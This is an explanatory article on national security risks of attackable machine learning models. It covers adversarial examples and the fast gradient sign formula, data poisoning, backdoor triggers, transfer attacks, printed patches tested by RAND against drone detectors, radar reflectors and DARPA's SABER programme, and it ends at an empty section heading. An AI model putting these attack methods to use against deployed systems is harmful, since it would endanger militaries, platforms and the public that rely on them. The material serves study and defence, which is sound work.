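# National security risks of vulnerable machine learning models in critical systems and under manipulation by states

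## How learned classifiers fail and why states worry about it

A learned classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, sound recording, file or social media post, to one of several categories, using rules learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Armed forces use classifiers to search drone and satellite imagery for vehicles and weapons. Email providers use them to stop malware, and online platforms use them and related programs to remove fake accounts and decide what each user sees. An *object detector* labels each object it finds in an image and, unlike a plain classifier, also marks where the object is.

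Machine learning models make mistakes that their developers have trouble predicting, and someone who studies a model can often cause such mistakes deliberately. These weaknesses may threaten national security in two ways. First, a model in a critical system may fail, by accident or through sabotage, and lead a state to miss an attack or strike the wrong target. Second, a hostile state may exploit weaknesses in the models that filter, rank and summarise information to shape what another country's citizens see and believe.

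### Learning from labelled examples

An air force that wants a program to pick out missile launchers in aerial photographs might collect many thousands of photographs and have people label each one "launcher" or "no launcher". The program is a formula that turns the brightness values of an image's pixels into a single score. The formula contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means running each photograph through the formula, comparing the score with the human label, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the number of parameters at anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions. In a neural network, the usual design for images, the parameters set the strength of the connections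 between layers of simple calculating units.

Training keeps any pattern that lowers the error. If most launchers in the training images stand on sand and most lorries stand on tarmac, sand becomes evidence for a launcher. Nobody intended this rule, and it will quite possibly go unnoticed because the model's weights come without explanations. Lohn stresses that nothing in training separates the patterns the developers wanted from the ones they did not.

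A classifier's answer usually comes with a confidence score, such as "launcher, 97%". A final step in the program converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1, which in most designs add up to 1 across the categories. These numbers look like probabilities, and on inputs much like the training data they may serve as rough ones, though only a separate check can confirm this. On other inputs they show only how far one category's raw score exceeds the others. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits and has no category for "none of these". For 98% of the noise images, the network gave some digit a score above 50%, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%.

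Before a classifier is used, its developers test it on labelled examples held back from training, and its accuracy is the share of those examples it gets right. The held-back examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so the model may do worse on images taken later or over another country if they look different. Siva Kumar and Anderson give an example in *AI Security*, an excerpt from their 2023 book on attacks against machine learning. An experimental US Air Force model for detecting surface-to-surface missiles showed about 90% accuracy at first, but an Air Force official said it was right maybe 25% of the time in field testing. The model had learned from missiles at an oblique angle, and the field test included vertical ones. The Air Force never deployed it.

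### Routes to failure

The missile detector is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use. Snow, a new camera, fresh paint or a different enemy can each cause it. Distribution shift is the only route to failure that does not require an opponent. Siva Kumar and Anderson report that prize-winning vision models had error rates of 98% on a collection of real, unaltered photographs. That figure is extreme because researchers had selected photographs that confuse such models.

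An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Lohn made several in an afternoon, including one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a stone building at Georgetown. A common image classifier, which had no category for universities, reasonably labelled the original photograph "castle" with 85.8% confidence. Lohn then changed a large number of pixels by amounts too small for a person to spot easily, and the classifier labelled the building a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. An *adversarial patch* is an alteration in the form of a printed or painted pattern that someone places in front of a camera.

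In *data poisoning*, the attacker places material in the training data to change what the model learns. The attacker does not have to break in, because developers gather much of their data from public sources. Lohn describes a malware author who first distributes a harmless program that resembles the malware. An antivirus model that keeps learning from new files then learns to treat the whole family as safe. Something similar happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that kept learning from its conversations. Microsoft had prepared Tay for abusive individuals but, according to Siva Kumar and Anderson, not for a crowd of pranksters acting together. The company withdrew Tay within 16 hours.

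A *backdoor*, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In one scenario from Siva Kumar and Anderson, a face-recognition lock works properly except that it admits anyone with a panda sticker on their forehead. Ordinary testing will not reveal the flaw because no test image contains the sticker. The US government therefore funded a research programme, TrojAI, to look for other ways of finding such triggers.

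An opponent can also manipulate what a model retrieves or ranks without altering the model itself. Many chatbots use a large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text to continue or answer text, and fetch current web pages before they answer. Whoever fills the web with suitable pages may change the answer. A *recommender*, the model that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, relies on signals such as views and likes, which fake accounts can supply. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in 2024 amid suspicion of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. In these cases the model may be working exactly as its makers intended, but on fraudulent inputs.

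### The arithmetic of an adversarial example

Why should a change that people cannot see turn a building into a dinosaur? The easiest place to look is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Say that a positive score means "launcher" and a negative one "no launcher". An attacker may change each input by a small amount e, up or down, and wants to push the score up. The best choice is to follow the sign of each weight: add e to the input where the weight is positive and subtract e where it is negative. Every input then adds e times the size of its weight, and none of the contributions cancel. In total:

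change in score = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n

Here m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, has 10,000 inputs. If m is 0.01 and e is 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, the score moves by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. A score of −1 therefore becomes +1. Under the logistic function, the standard way of turning a linear score into a confidence, the confidence in "launcher" rises from 27% to 73%. To hide a real launcher, the attacker reverses the sign of every pixel change.

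Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If 0.02 is added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, the contributions mostly cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical change in the score is 0.02, a hundredth of the change the deliberate pattern produced. So a classifier can cope well with dust, drizzle and a grainy camera and still fail against a faint pattern designed to fool it. Training on noise does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with random noise added, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples.

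In the formula, the attack's effect grows with the number of inputs. Each change can be tiny if there are enough of them, and a standard colour image for a modern network holds 150,528 numbers. Lohn likewise tells policymakers that every pixel gives an attacker one more thing to adjust, and that models with few inputs often hold up better. A designer could shrink the weights, but that would also weaken the response to real launchers. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used an e of 0.25, which is a visible change, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them easily.

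In a neural network no pixel has a fixed weight, because its effect depends on the other pixels. Calculus supplies a substitute. Training already involves working out how the error would respond to a slight change in each parameter, and the same calculation shows how it would respond to a slight change in each pixel. The *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses those responses as if they were weights:

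altered input = x + e × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the error measure used in training. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the change in J for a small change in each pixel. The attack moves each pixel by e in the direction that increases J, and it finds all the directions in one pass through the network. With an e of 0.25, a network that reads digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, at an average confidence of 97.6%. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, illustrates the method with a photograph of a robin that a network had recognised with 98% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255 produced a wrong label. Later attacks take many small steps instead of one large one and do more damage.

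Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the central assumption of that explanation, that a network's response stays linear between an image and its altered copy, and found the opposite: the response is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above remains a good recipe for an attack, but it is at best an incomplete explanation of why networks are vulnerable to it.

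A newer theory is that small changes to an image can fool a network because it classifies too wide a range of images as, say, a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the set of all images that a network confidently places in one category. For small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, the set had roughly 3,060 dimensions, or independent directions of variation, whereas real photographs of one kind of thing vary in 10 or 20. If nearly the whole space of possible images lies close to "cat", then so does any photograph of a dog, and a small change will make the network classify it as a cat. The evidence comes from a toy model and from correlations across 18 networks, so this is still a hypothesis.

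The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers add such examples, with correct labels, to the training data. It helps a good deal, but after more than a decade of work, networks are still less accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. In one comparison, an ordinary network scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% once an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. One of the best-defended networks scored 71% under the same conditions.

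### Attacking a model from outside

The fast gradient sign method requires the model's parameters, which makes it a *white-box attack*. Armed forces and platforms do not usually publish theirs. A *black-box attack* does not need the parameters. It often relies on *transfer*, the tendency of an adversarial example built against one model to work on another. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate, which is another model for the same task, builds the adversarial example against it, and presents the result to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this works because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change to the input that fools one also fools the others. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported an early demonstration. Researchers sent 800 queries to commercial classifiers from Amazon and Google, used the answers to train surrogates,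 and built adversarial examples against those. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of the examples, and Google's misclassified 89%.

Later results are much more mixed. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested over a hundred attacks under the same conditions. The repeated-step version of the fast gradient sign method succeeded 99.6% of the time on the network it was built against, 36.5% on another network of a broadly similar type and 7.5% on one with a very different design. A stronger method scored 97.5%, 84.6% and 46.3% on the same three networks. Defences make attacks less effective still. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models. On small images, the average error of undefended models rose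 from 6% to 77%. The error of defended models rose from 12% to about 21%, and only when the attacker's surrogate was also a defended model. On larger, more realistic photographs, error rose less, from 24% to 57% for undefended models and from 28% to about 33% for defended ones.

Keeping a model secret protects it somewhat. Secrecy rules out white-box attacks and makes it harder to force a particular error. Lohn notes that his doctored photograph would probably mislead other classifiers too, but that without a copy of the model it would be hard to make them answer "triceratops". That difference matters in war, because an army hiding a launcher needs only a wrong answer, while one that wants a bus to register as a launcher needs a specific one. But a secret can leak or be captured, and Lohn compares his own position, with an exact copy of the target, to that of an army that has recovered a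 crashed spy drone. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model is robust. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers every pairing of 60 detectors of faked media, 3,540 pairs for each attack. Success depended heavily on the combination of target and surrogate (the model used to craft the attack), so a detector that withstood an attack built on one surrogate could be fooled by an attack built on another. The study concludes that hiding a model's details does not establish that it is robust.

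In nearly all of these experiments, researchers edit the image file itself. A hacker with access to a data link might be able to do that, but a vehicle crew using paint cannot, and their pattern has to work despite distance, glare, mud and changes in the drone's viewing angle. Siva Kumar and Anderson show a sweater whose printed pattern hides its wearer from object detectors in a controlled setting, but they say it is generally ineffective elsewhere.

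### Rare targets and decoys

A detector can perform as its makers promised and still be of little use if its target is rare. Suppose a region has 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers, and a detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It flags 19 launchers and misses one, a *false negative*. It also flags about 200 of the other 9,980 vehicles, which are *false positives*. Only 19 of the roughly 219 alarms are real, fewer than one in eleven, because the *base rate*, the share of launchers among all the vehicles examined, is so low. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness when the target is this rare. The detector classifies 98% of the vehicles correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.8% correctly.

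Now the opponent puts out 100 decoys, each of which fools the detector 80% of the time. That adds 80 false alarms, for a total of 299 alarms, and the share that are real drops from about 9% to 6%. This is only a nuisance on its own, but the effect is larger after someone checks the alarms. Suppose an analyst throws out nine in ten of the ordinary false alarms, but the decoys fool her too.

| | On the ground | Alarms | Alarms after the analyst's check |
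|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Ordinary vehicles | 9,980 | about 200 | about 20 |
| Decoys | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Without decoys, about half of the alarms that pass the check are real launchers. With them, it is about one in six.

Armies have long used decoys to fool people. Learned detectors could be fooled by a cheaper kind, a pattern that the model classifies as a launcher but that looks unremarkable to a person. An analyst with time to look would dismiss it at once, so the danger depends on whether anyone checks the model's output. People often stop checking a system that is usually right. This is called *over-reliance*, which means trusting an automated system to do a check that it does not do or does badly.

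### Who makes the security claim

The most prominent official statement of both parts of the claim came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress set it up in 2018 with 15 commissioners, many of them from technology companies, under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and it delivered its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the summary of the report's opening chapter, lists "adversarial AI" among five threats and says it "is not hypothetical". However, the attacks it cites were on commercial systems, and it names none on military systems. It cites a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their models, and it calls for dedicated teams to attack the government's own systems before an enemy does.

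NSCAI called the prospect of adversaries using machine learning to manipulate citizens' beliefs "a gathering storm". It expected propaganda campaigns to tailor a message to each of a million people instead of sending them all the same one, and it warned that ranking algorithms could spread the material further. Much of this concerns AI as the attacker's tool rather than weaknesses in the defender's models, but both concerns apply to the filters that platforms use against fake accounts. Siva Kumar and Anderson cite reporting from 2021 on more than 300 Chinese-backed accounts that posted a video attacking Mike Pompeo, the former US secretary of state, over his support for the Uyghurs. Each post ended in a few random characters, which were enough to get past Twitter's spam filter without a gradient-based attack.

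Lohn, writing a few months before the commission reported, deals mainly with critical systems and is more guarded. He argues that all machine learning models are open to attack, that the tools for attacking them are free to download, and that defenders appear to be losing. But he adds that a vulnerable component doesn't necessarily make the whole system vulnerable. A sticker may cause a car's camera to read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, but the car can still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic or its map shows a junction. He recommends this kind of redundancy and human oversight. He doubts that the United States would gain much from attacking other countries' models, since it has the most to lose if such attacks become normal.

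Other armed forces have taken up the idea. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe a 2021 document used by the Chinese army that treats data as the weak point of American military AI and discusses deceiving, manipulating and exhausting it. The document is evidence of interest in such attacks, but not that one has taken place. In a December 2025 essay for The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, Shaza Arif warns that a commander who acts on spoofed radar or misclassified imagery may escalate a conflict when neither side intended to. Her examples, which include poisoned sonar classifiers that confuse friendly and hostile ships, are hypothetical. She also notes that the usual remedy, a human check, sacrifices some of the speed for which forces adopt these models.

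Sceptics reply that an opponent can usually get the same result more cheaply with nets, decoys and lies. RAND, a research organisation, tested printed patterns against a drone's camera and found such attacks much harder to carry out in the field than laboratory results suggest.

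## RAND's test of printed patterns against a drone's camera

RAND's study is the most direct public test of whether laboratory attacks on detectors would work in war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks that hide objects from American military models and concluded that they pose less risk than academic research implies. They argue that such attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target and are hard to carry out physically, and that cheaper methods would often serve an opponent better. Lohn, who wrote the CSET primer, is one of the seven authors. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the research, which the team completed in August 2021 and RAND published in December 2022. Other physical tests mostly support the study's conclusion, although in one, printed patches worked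 from greater heights.

### Hiding a vehicle from three sensors

In the study's near-future scenario, American forces, called Blue, are searching for a valuable asset that an enemy, Red, wants to hide. Blue collects far more data from cameras, imaging radar and radio interception than its analysts can look at. Models therefore screen all three feeds, another program combines their detections, and people check only the positive ones. Analysts lose some time to false alarms, but they never see a vehicle that the models miss.

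Zhang and colleagues assumed that Red cannot edit Blue's images or recordings directly, so Red has to change the vehicle's appearance or the signals the vehicle sends out. A hacker who could edit the files would already be inside Blue's network and could do worse things there. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that, for an attacker with access to the computers, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones.

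### What Red needs to know

To measure the value of inside knowledge, the team trained a simple neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories such as cars, dogs and ships. The network labelled 73% of test images correctly. The researchers then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much information Red had. When Red lacked Blue's network, it trained a substitute and relied on attacks designed against the substitute also working on Blue's network.

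| What Red knows about Blue's model | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Guessing at random among ten equally common categories would score 10%, so even the least informed attack left Blue's classifier close to useless. When the team blurred Red's training images to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

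These figures cast doubt on the claim that military models are protected because attackers need to know a lot about them. Zhang and colleagues advise Blue to guard its parameters and training data, but they say in a note that revealing such details gave Red only a minor advantage. However, the experiment may overstate the attacker's chances. Red could alter every pixel of the image file, and the researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that Red's substitute may have closely resembled Blue's network. In a larger comparison by Wang and colleagues, attacks transferred much less well when the target had a very different design.

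Two possible defences had drawbacks. Blue could hold spare models in reserve and switch to one if it learned that Red had stolen the current model. But each spare needs its own share of the training data, and models trained on a third of the data scored only 10% to 12% under the black-box attack. Shuffling the pixels of every image before classification made the attacks much less effective but reduced the model's normal accuracy by 20%.

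### The Jeep in the desert

For the field trial, the team took a Jeep Wrangler, a drone photographer and a set of printed patches to a property in Kern County, California. The drone filmed the moving Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In some runs the Jeep carried patches or passed patches on the ground, and in others there were no patches. The companion paper *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 22 video sequences, most of them shot mainly from 400 feet. Glare, dust and trees interfered with both the detectors and the patches.

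The team ran three detectors of the same basic design on the footage. One was trained on satellite images, one on photographs of cars taken from aircraft, and one on drone footage of a Humvee in the desert. The team had full knowledge of all three when it designed the patches, which is the best case for an attacker. The patches cut detection to nearly zero when inserted digitally into images from the detectors' training collections.

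The printed patches did much less. In sample frames from 100 feet, the detectors identified the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly 100 feet the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", a stronger claim than the main report makes about the same trial. They acknowledge that some of their evaluations were qualitative and that none of the detectors was state of the art. The satellite-trained detector often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

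Height matters mainly because it reduces the number of pixels that the patch fills. The satellite images in the trial's training data show 30 centimetres of ground per pixel. At that scale, a poster of 1.2 by 0.84 metres, about the largest that fits on a car roof, fills roughly four pixels by three. That is too few to show an elaborate pattern, but the car is still about 15 pixels long, so a detector may well find it. A sharper camera or longer lens that put twice as many pixels across the patch would capture the pattern in the same detail from about twice the height. The figure of 100 feet therefore applies only to the drone, camera and patches used in this trial.

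Zhang and colleagues extrapolate from the trial to surveillance aircraft flying at 25,000 feet and watching from up to 250 kilometres away. They estimate that Red would need patches at least the size of football fields against these aircraft, which would be feasible only for targets that seldom move. Nobody tested this, but the geometry supports it, because a patch on a vehicle can't be larger than the vehicle, and a detector can often recognise a vehicle from less detail than a patch needs to work.

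### Other patches seen from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had more success. They fixed printed patches to three cars, or laid them alongside, filmed the cars from above, and compared the detector's scores with footage of the same cars without patches. On average, the score fell by 25% in the weakest case and 80% in the strongest. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put the cameras at about 40 and 60 metres, or 130 and 200 feet, which is above the height at which RAND's patches failed. (Woo and Lee's physical results repeat those of the 2021 trial, which they credit, so they do not count as a second test.)

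The 2021 trial favoured the attacker because the researchers had full access to the detector and designed the patches using images of the two places where they later filmed. Lowering an object's score also does not necessarily hide it, since a detector still reports any object that scores above its threshold.

Part of the effect may have come simply from covering the roof. Woo and Lee tested this digitally. Their detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and correctly labelling objects, was 56% on unaltered images. A patch of random patterns on the car roof lowered it to 20%, and a patch designed to fool the detector lowered it to 6%. Most of the drop therefore required no knowledge of the model, which supports RAND's point about cheap alternatives but is also a risk for anyone who relies on the detector.

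The most recent of these trials is inconclusive. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs using only colours that a particular printer could produce, and removed detail too fine for the camera. A two-metre decal seen at 5.6 centimetres per pixel is only about 36 pixels wide, so if the design is 256 elements wide, about seven elements blur together across each pixel. In simulation, the decals raised object detectors' failure rates by at most 2.6 percentage points compared with a control of the same size. Some models that label every pixel of an image, rather than drawing boxes, were more vulnerable. The printed decals had no detectable effect, but the trial was too small to rule out success rates of up to 13.3%, including the 12.1% predicted in simulation.

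### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues add an argument that would protect Blue even against a nearly perfect patch. Suppose the patch works in 99% of video frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. Then:

detections per second = 30 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.3

average time between detections = 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 seconds

They say this is enough for a clever program to follow the vehicle's path. They add in a note that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, so a failure in one frame does not make a failure in the next more likely. If the frames are independent, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for t seconds is 0.99^(30t), or about 5% for ten seconds and one in 70 million for a minute.

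Successive frames are not independent in practice. They are a thirtieth of a second apart, and the light, the viewing angle and the drone's height barely change in that time. RAND's own trial found that a patch's effect depended heavily on height. In the 2021 trial, one car in a car park kept 75% of its normal score under a patch while another kept 21%, a difference that came from the car and the lighting and so lasted from frame to frame. If the patch succeeds or fails for whole stretches of video at a time, the result changes completely:

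| Length of video that succeeds or fails together | Chance of staying hidden for a minute |
|---|---|
| A single frame | about 1 in 70 million |
| One second | 55% |
| Ten seconds | 94% |
| The whole minute | 99% |

Every row averages 18 exposed frames a minute, but the rows differ in how those frames are spread. With correlated errors, most minutes contain no detections and a few contain a long run of them. Blue can more easily recognise a long run as a real vehicle, so correlation helps Blue once a run starts, but Blue may wait a long time for one.

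The argument has another weakness, even if the frames are independent. Detectors also raise false alarms in single frames, and programs commonly suppress these by requiring several detections close together. If Blue's program requires three detections within a block of ten frames, it will detect a vehicle whose patch has 99% success only about once every 50 minutes. Blue benefits from a sighting every 3.3 seconds only if it acts on isolated detections.

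The patches RAND tested fell far short of 99%, so this does not make them effective. It does mean that Blue should not count on video alone to defeat a better patch.

### Radar reflectors and disguised voices

Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a moving sensor receives into one detailed image. It works at night and through vegetation, but reading the images takes specialist training, which makes it tempting to use a model instead. Printed patterns have no effect on radar, so Zhang and colleagues examined corner reflectors, which are cheap, portable objects that send radar pulses back to the sensor and appear as bright spots in the image.

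The RAND team trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle, set into larger scenes, and it reached a mean average precision of 57%. Adding the simulated reflection of a one-foot reflector to the centre of each vehicle lowered the score to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random made no difference. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56%, and Red's advantage almost disappeared.

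The team did not test reflectors against a real radar, and it tested the retrained detector only with reflectors at the centre of the vehicle. The team expects that a large enough reflector, or several together, could obscure the scene completely. But bright spots attract attention, and Blue could respond by sending a camera. Red could also transmit false radar signals, but the team does not count this as a weakness of the model because the signals might deceive human analysts as well.

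For radio interception, the team tried to disguise voices from a program that identifies Mandarin speakers, which normally named the right speaker 82% of the time. An adversarial attack, which adds noise too faint for people to notice, lowered this to 70%. Cruder methods generally worked better. Ordinary static lowered accuracy to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate (the number of sound measurements per second) lowered it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which people could not hear, hurt accuracy. Turning down the volume was the least effective method, lowering accuracy to 75%.

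The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarial attack's inventors designed it against programs that transcribe speech, and it was much stronger on that task. The team made a recording in which people hear "we plan on retreating" and the program transcribes "continue forward". The attack failed when broadcast over radio, but Zhang and colleagues cite a newer one that succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air in laboratory conditions. They thought attacks on speech models might be approaching military usefulness.

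An opponent can lower the model's accuracy by 50 percentage points with crude methods that require no knowledge of machine learning. This gives a commander who relies on the model more reason to worry, although RAND treats it as a reason to worry less about adversarial attacks. Blue could reduce this particular weakness by training its model on recordings with many different sampling rates.

### Combining the sensors

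A patch that fools a camera does nothing to a radar or a radio receiver. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that a system combining all three would defeat most attacks, though they did not build and test one. The benefit depends on how the system combines the detections. Suppose each sensor finds the vehicle 80% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary vehicles, and that the sensors' errors are independent:

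| Blue raises an alarm when | Target missed | Target missed if Red fools the camera | Ordinary vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 0.8% | 4% | 5.9% |
| At least two sensors detect it | 10.4% | 36% | 0.1% |

Counting a detection by any one sensor makes the camera attack nearly harmless, but this rule produces almost 600 false alarms in a region with 9,980 ordinary vehicles. Requiring a majority of sensors to agree reduces the false alarms to about 12, but Red can then more than triple the number of misses by fooling one sensor.

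Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experimental Uber car that hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. They report that two of the car's three sensors (a camera, radar and a laser scanner) failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, discarding the record of her movements each time. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems keep a continuous record of each object even when its label changes.

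Experiments at sea give some support to combining sensors. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested attacks and defences on autonomous vessels. Their system, which compares several sources of information and adds further checks, reduced the losses from successful patch attacks by up to 100%, but reduced those from coordinated attacks on several inputs by at most 35%. They also found that an attacker could get past a basic combined system by pairing a small object such as a buoy, which the camera and radar really detect, with false messages on the radio system that ships use to report their identity and position. The sources then match, and the system reports a vessel that isn't there.

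### Detecting an attack and patching the model

Zhang and colleagues expect both sides in a war to suffer failures and think the side that reacts faster will gain the advantage. They compare the contest to the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. It was important then to notice quickly that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and field a replacement.

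The RAND researchers describe a three-stage cycle for responding to an attack on a model. Blue first has to detect the attack, which may take any length of time because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical warnings. Developing a software patch or a new tactic then takes days to weeks. Finally, sending out the software takes hours, while training personnel takes weeks. Once Blue has examples of an attack, it can retrain the model against them, as the radar experiment showed, so Red may be able to use each attack only once. Red is unlikely to keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if Blue can recognise each new one within days.

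Detection is the slow and unpredictable part. An attack that hides a vehicle produces no alarm, and in RAND's scenario people look only at alarms. Blue might learn of the attack only when the vehicle does something, such as firing a missile. RAND acknowledges this disadvantage and recommends support teams that watch for patterns of failure. Blue would also need to check a sample of the images in which its models found nothing, which takes up the analyst time that the models were supposed to save. Retraining fixes one known attack, but Red can design another against the updated model.

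### The decoys RAND left out

Red could also try to create false positives, but RAND did not study this, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to limited resources and time and the sponsor's preference. They recognise that many false alarms could occupy Blue's analysts until Blue had to ignore the system. They also note that using decoys exposes them, because Blue can use every false alarm as an example for retraining.

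The omission matters because some of the study's reassurance does not apply to decoys. A pattern meant to hide a vehicle has to work in nearly every frame, but a decoy may need to work only occasionally. If Blue's program responds to single detections, the 3.3-second argument also applies to a decoy: one that fools the detector in just 1% of frames will produce an alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. Requiring several detections close together would remove most of those alarms, but it would also make Red's hidden vehicle harder to detect. Combining sensors involves the same tradeoff, because a system that accepts any single detection makes vehicles harder to hide but is easier to flood with false alarms.

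Printed decoys would still face the same problems of distance, dust and glare as the patches on the Jeep, and an inflatable launcher might work better. RAND's results cannot show which is more effective.

RAND's later study for the British foreign ministry, *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), considers how attacks on military models could affect escalation and trust between states. It does not retest whether patches work.

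### DARPA's SABER programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, is more cautious than RAND. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The agency agrees with RAND that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, but it does not conclude that the risk is low. Its announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), notes that most demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model.

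An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), focused on defences and tools for testing them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Working On Technology To Prevent AI Killing Machines From Turning Rogue*, its products included a virtual platform for evaluating defences, a software toolbox, and a dataset for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors. GARD also passed some tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

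The SABER programme is to test complete vehicles. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme's manager to possible contractors, describes two exercises. In one, a team of attackers tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle crossing difficult terrain. In the other, the team tries to make an autonomous drone fail in a reconnaissance or strike mission. The attackers may combine physical objects, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare. RAND excluded hacking because an intruder in the network has more destructive options. However, an attacker who can interfere with one sensor's data might use that access to make a patch work.

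Bastian proposes to score the attackers with a formula:

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

R is the team's effectiveness. For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed, while T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale. The three weights θ add up to 1 and reflect the importance of each factor. If the weights are equal, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed and has a T and C of 0.5 scores 2. A slow or expensive attack scores badly, so the formula accounts for RAND's question about practicality. But R can also rise because an attack has become cheaper, even if it does no more damage. Bastian's targets, such as a 20% improvement over the first experiment by the third, measure the attackers' progress, and judging the danger to the vehicle would require the values of P.

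The plans fill several other gaps in the RAND study. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the agency will vary the attackers' knowledge of the target, that bidders must consider several sensors at once, and that the exercises will examine how easily defenders can notice an attack.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. The programme started slowly. *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) dates both companies' contracts to February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for SABER, announced its two-year contract in May. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes four months of planning followed by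 nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, which would end in about March 2027 if the planning began in February 2026. Participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication, so the results may not become public even then.

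## Tyres on Russian bombers and machine vision in the Ukraine war

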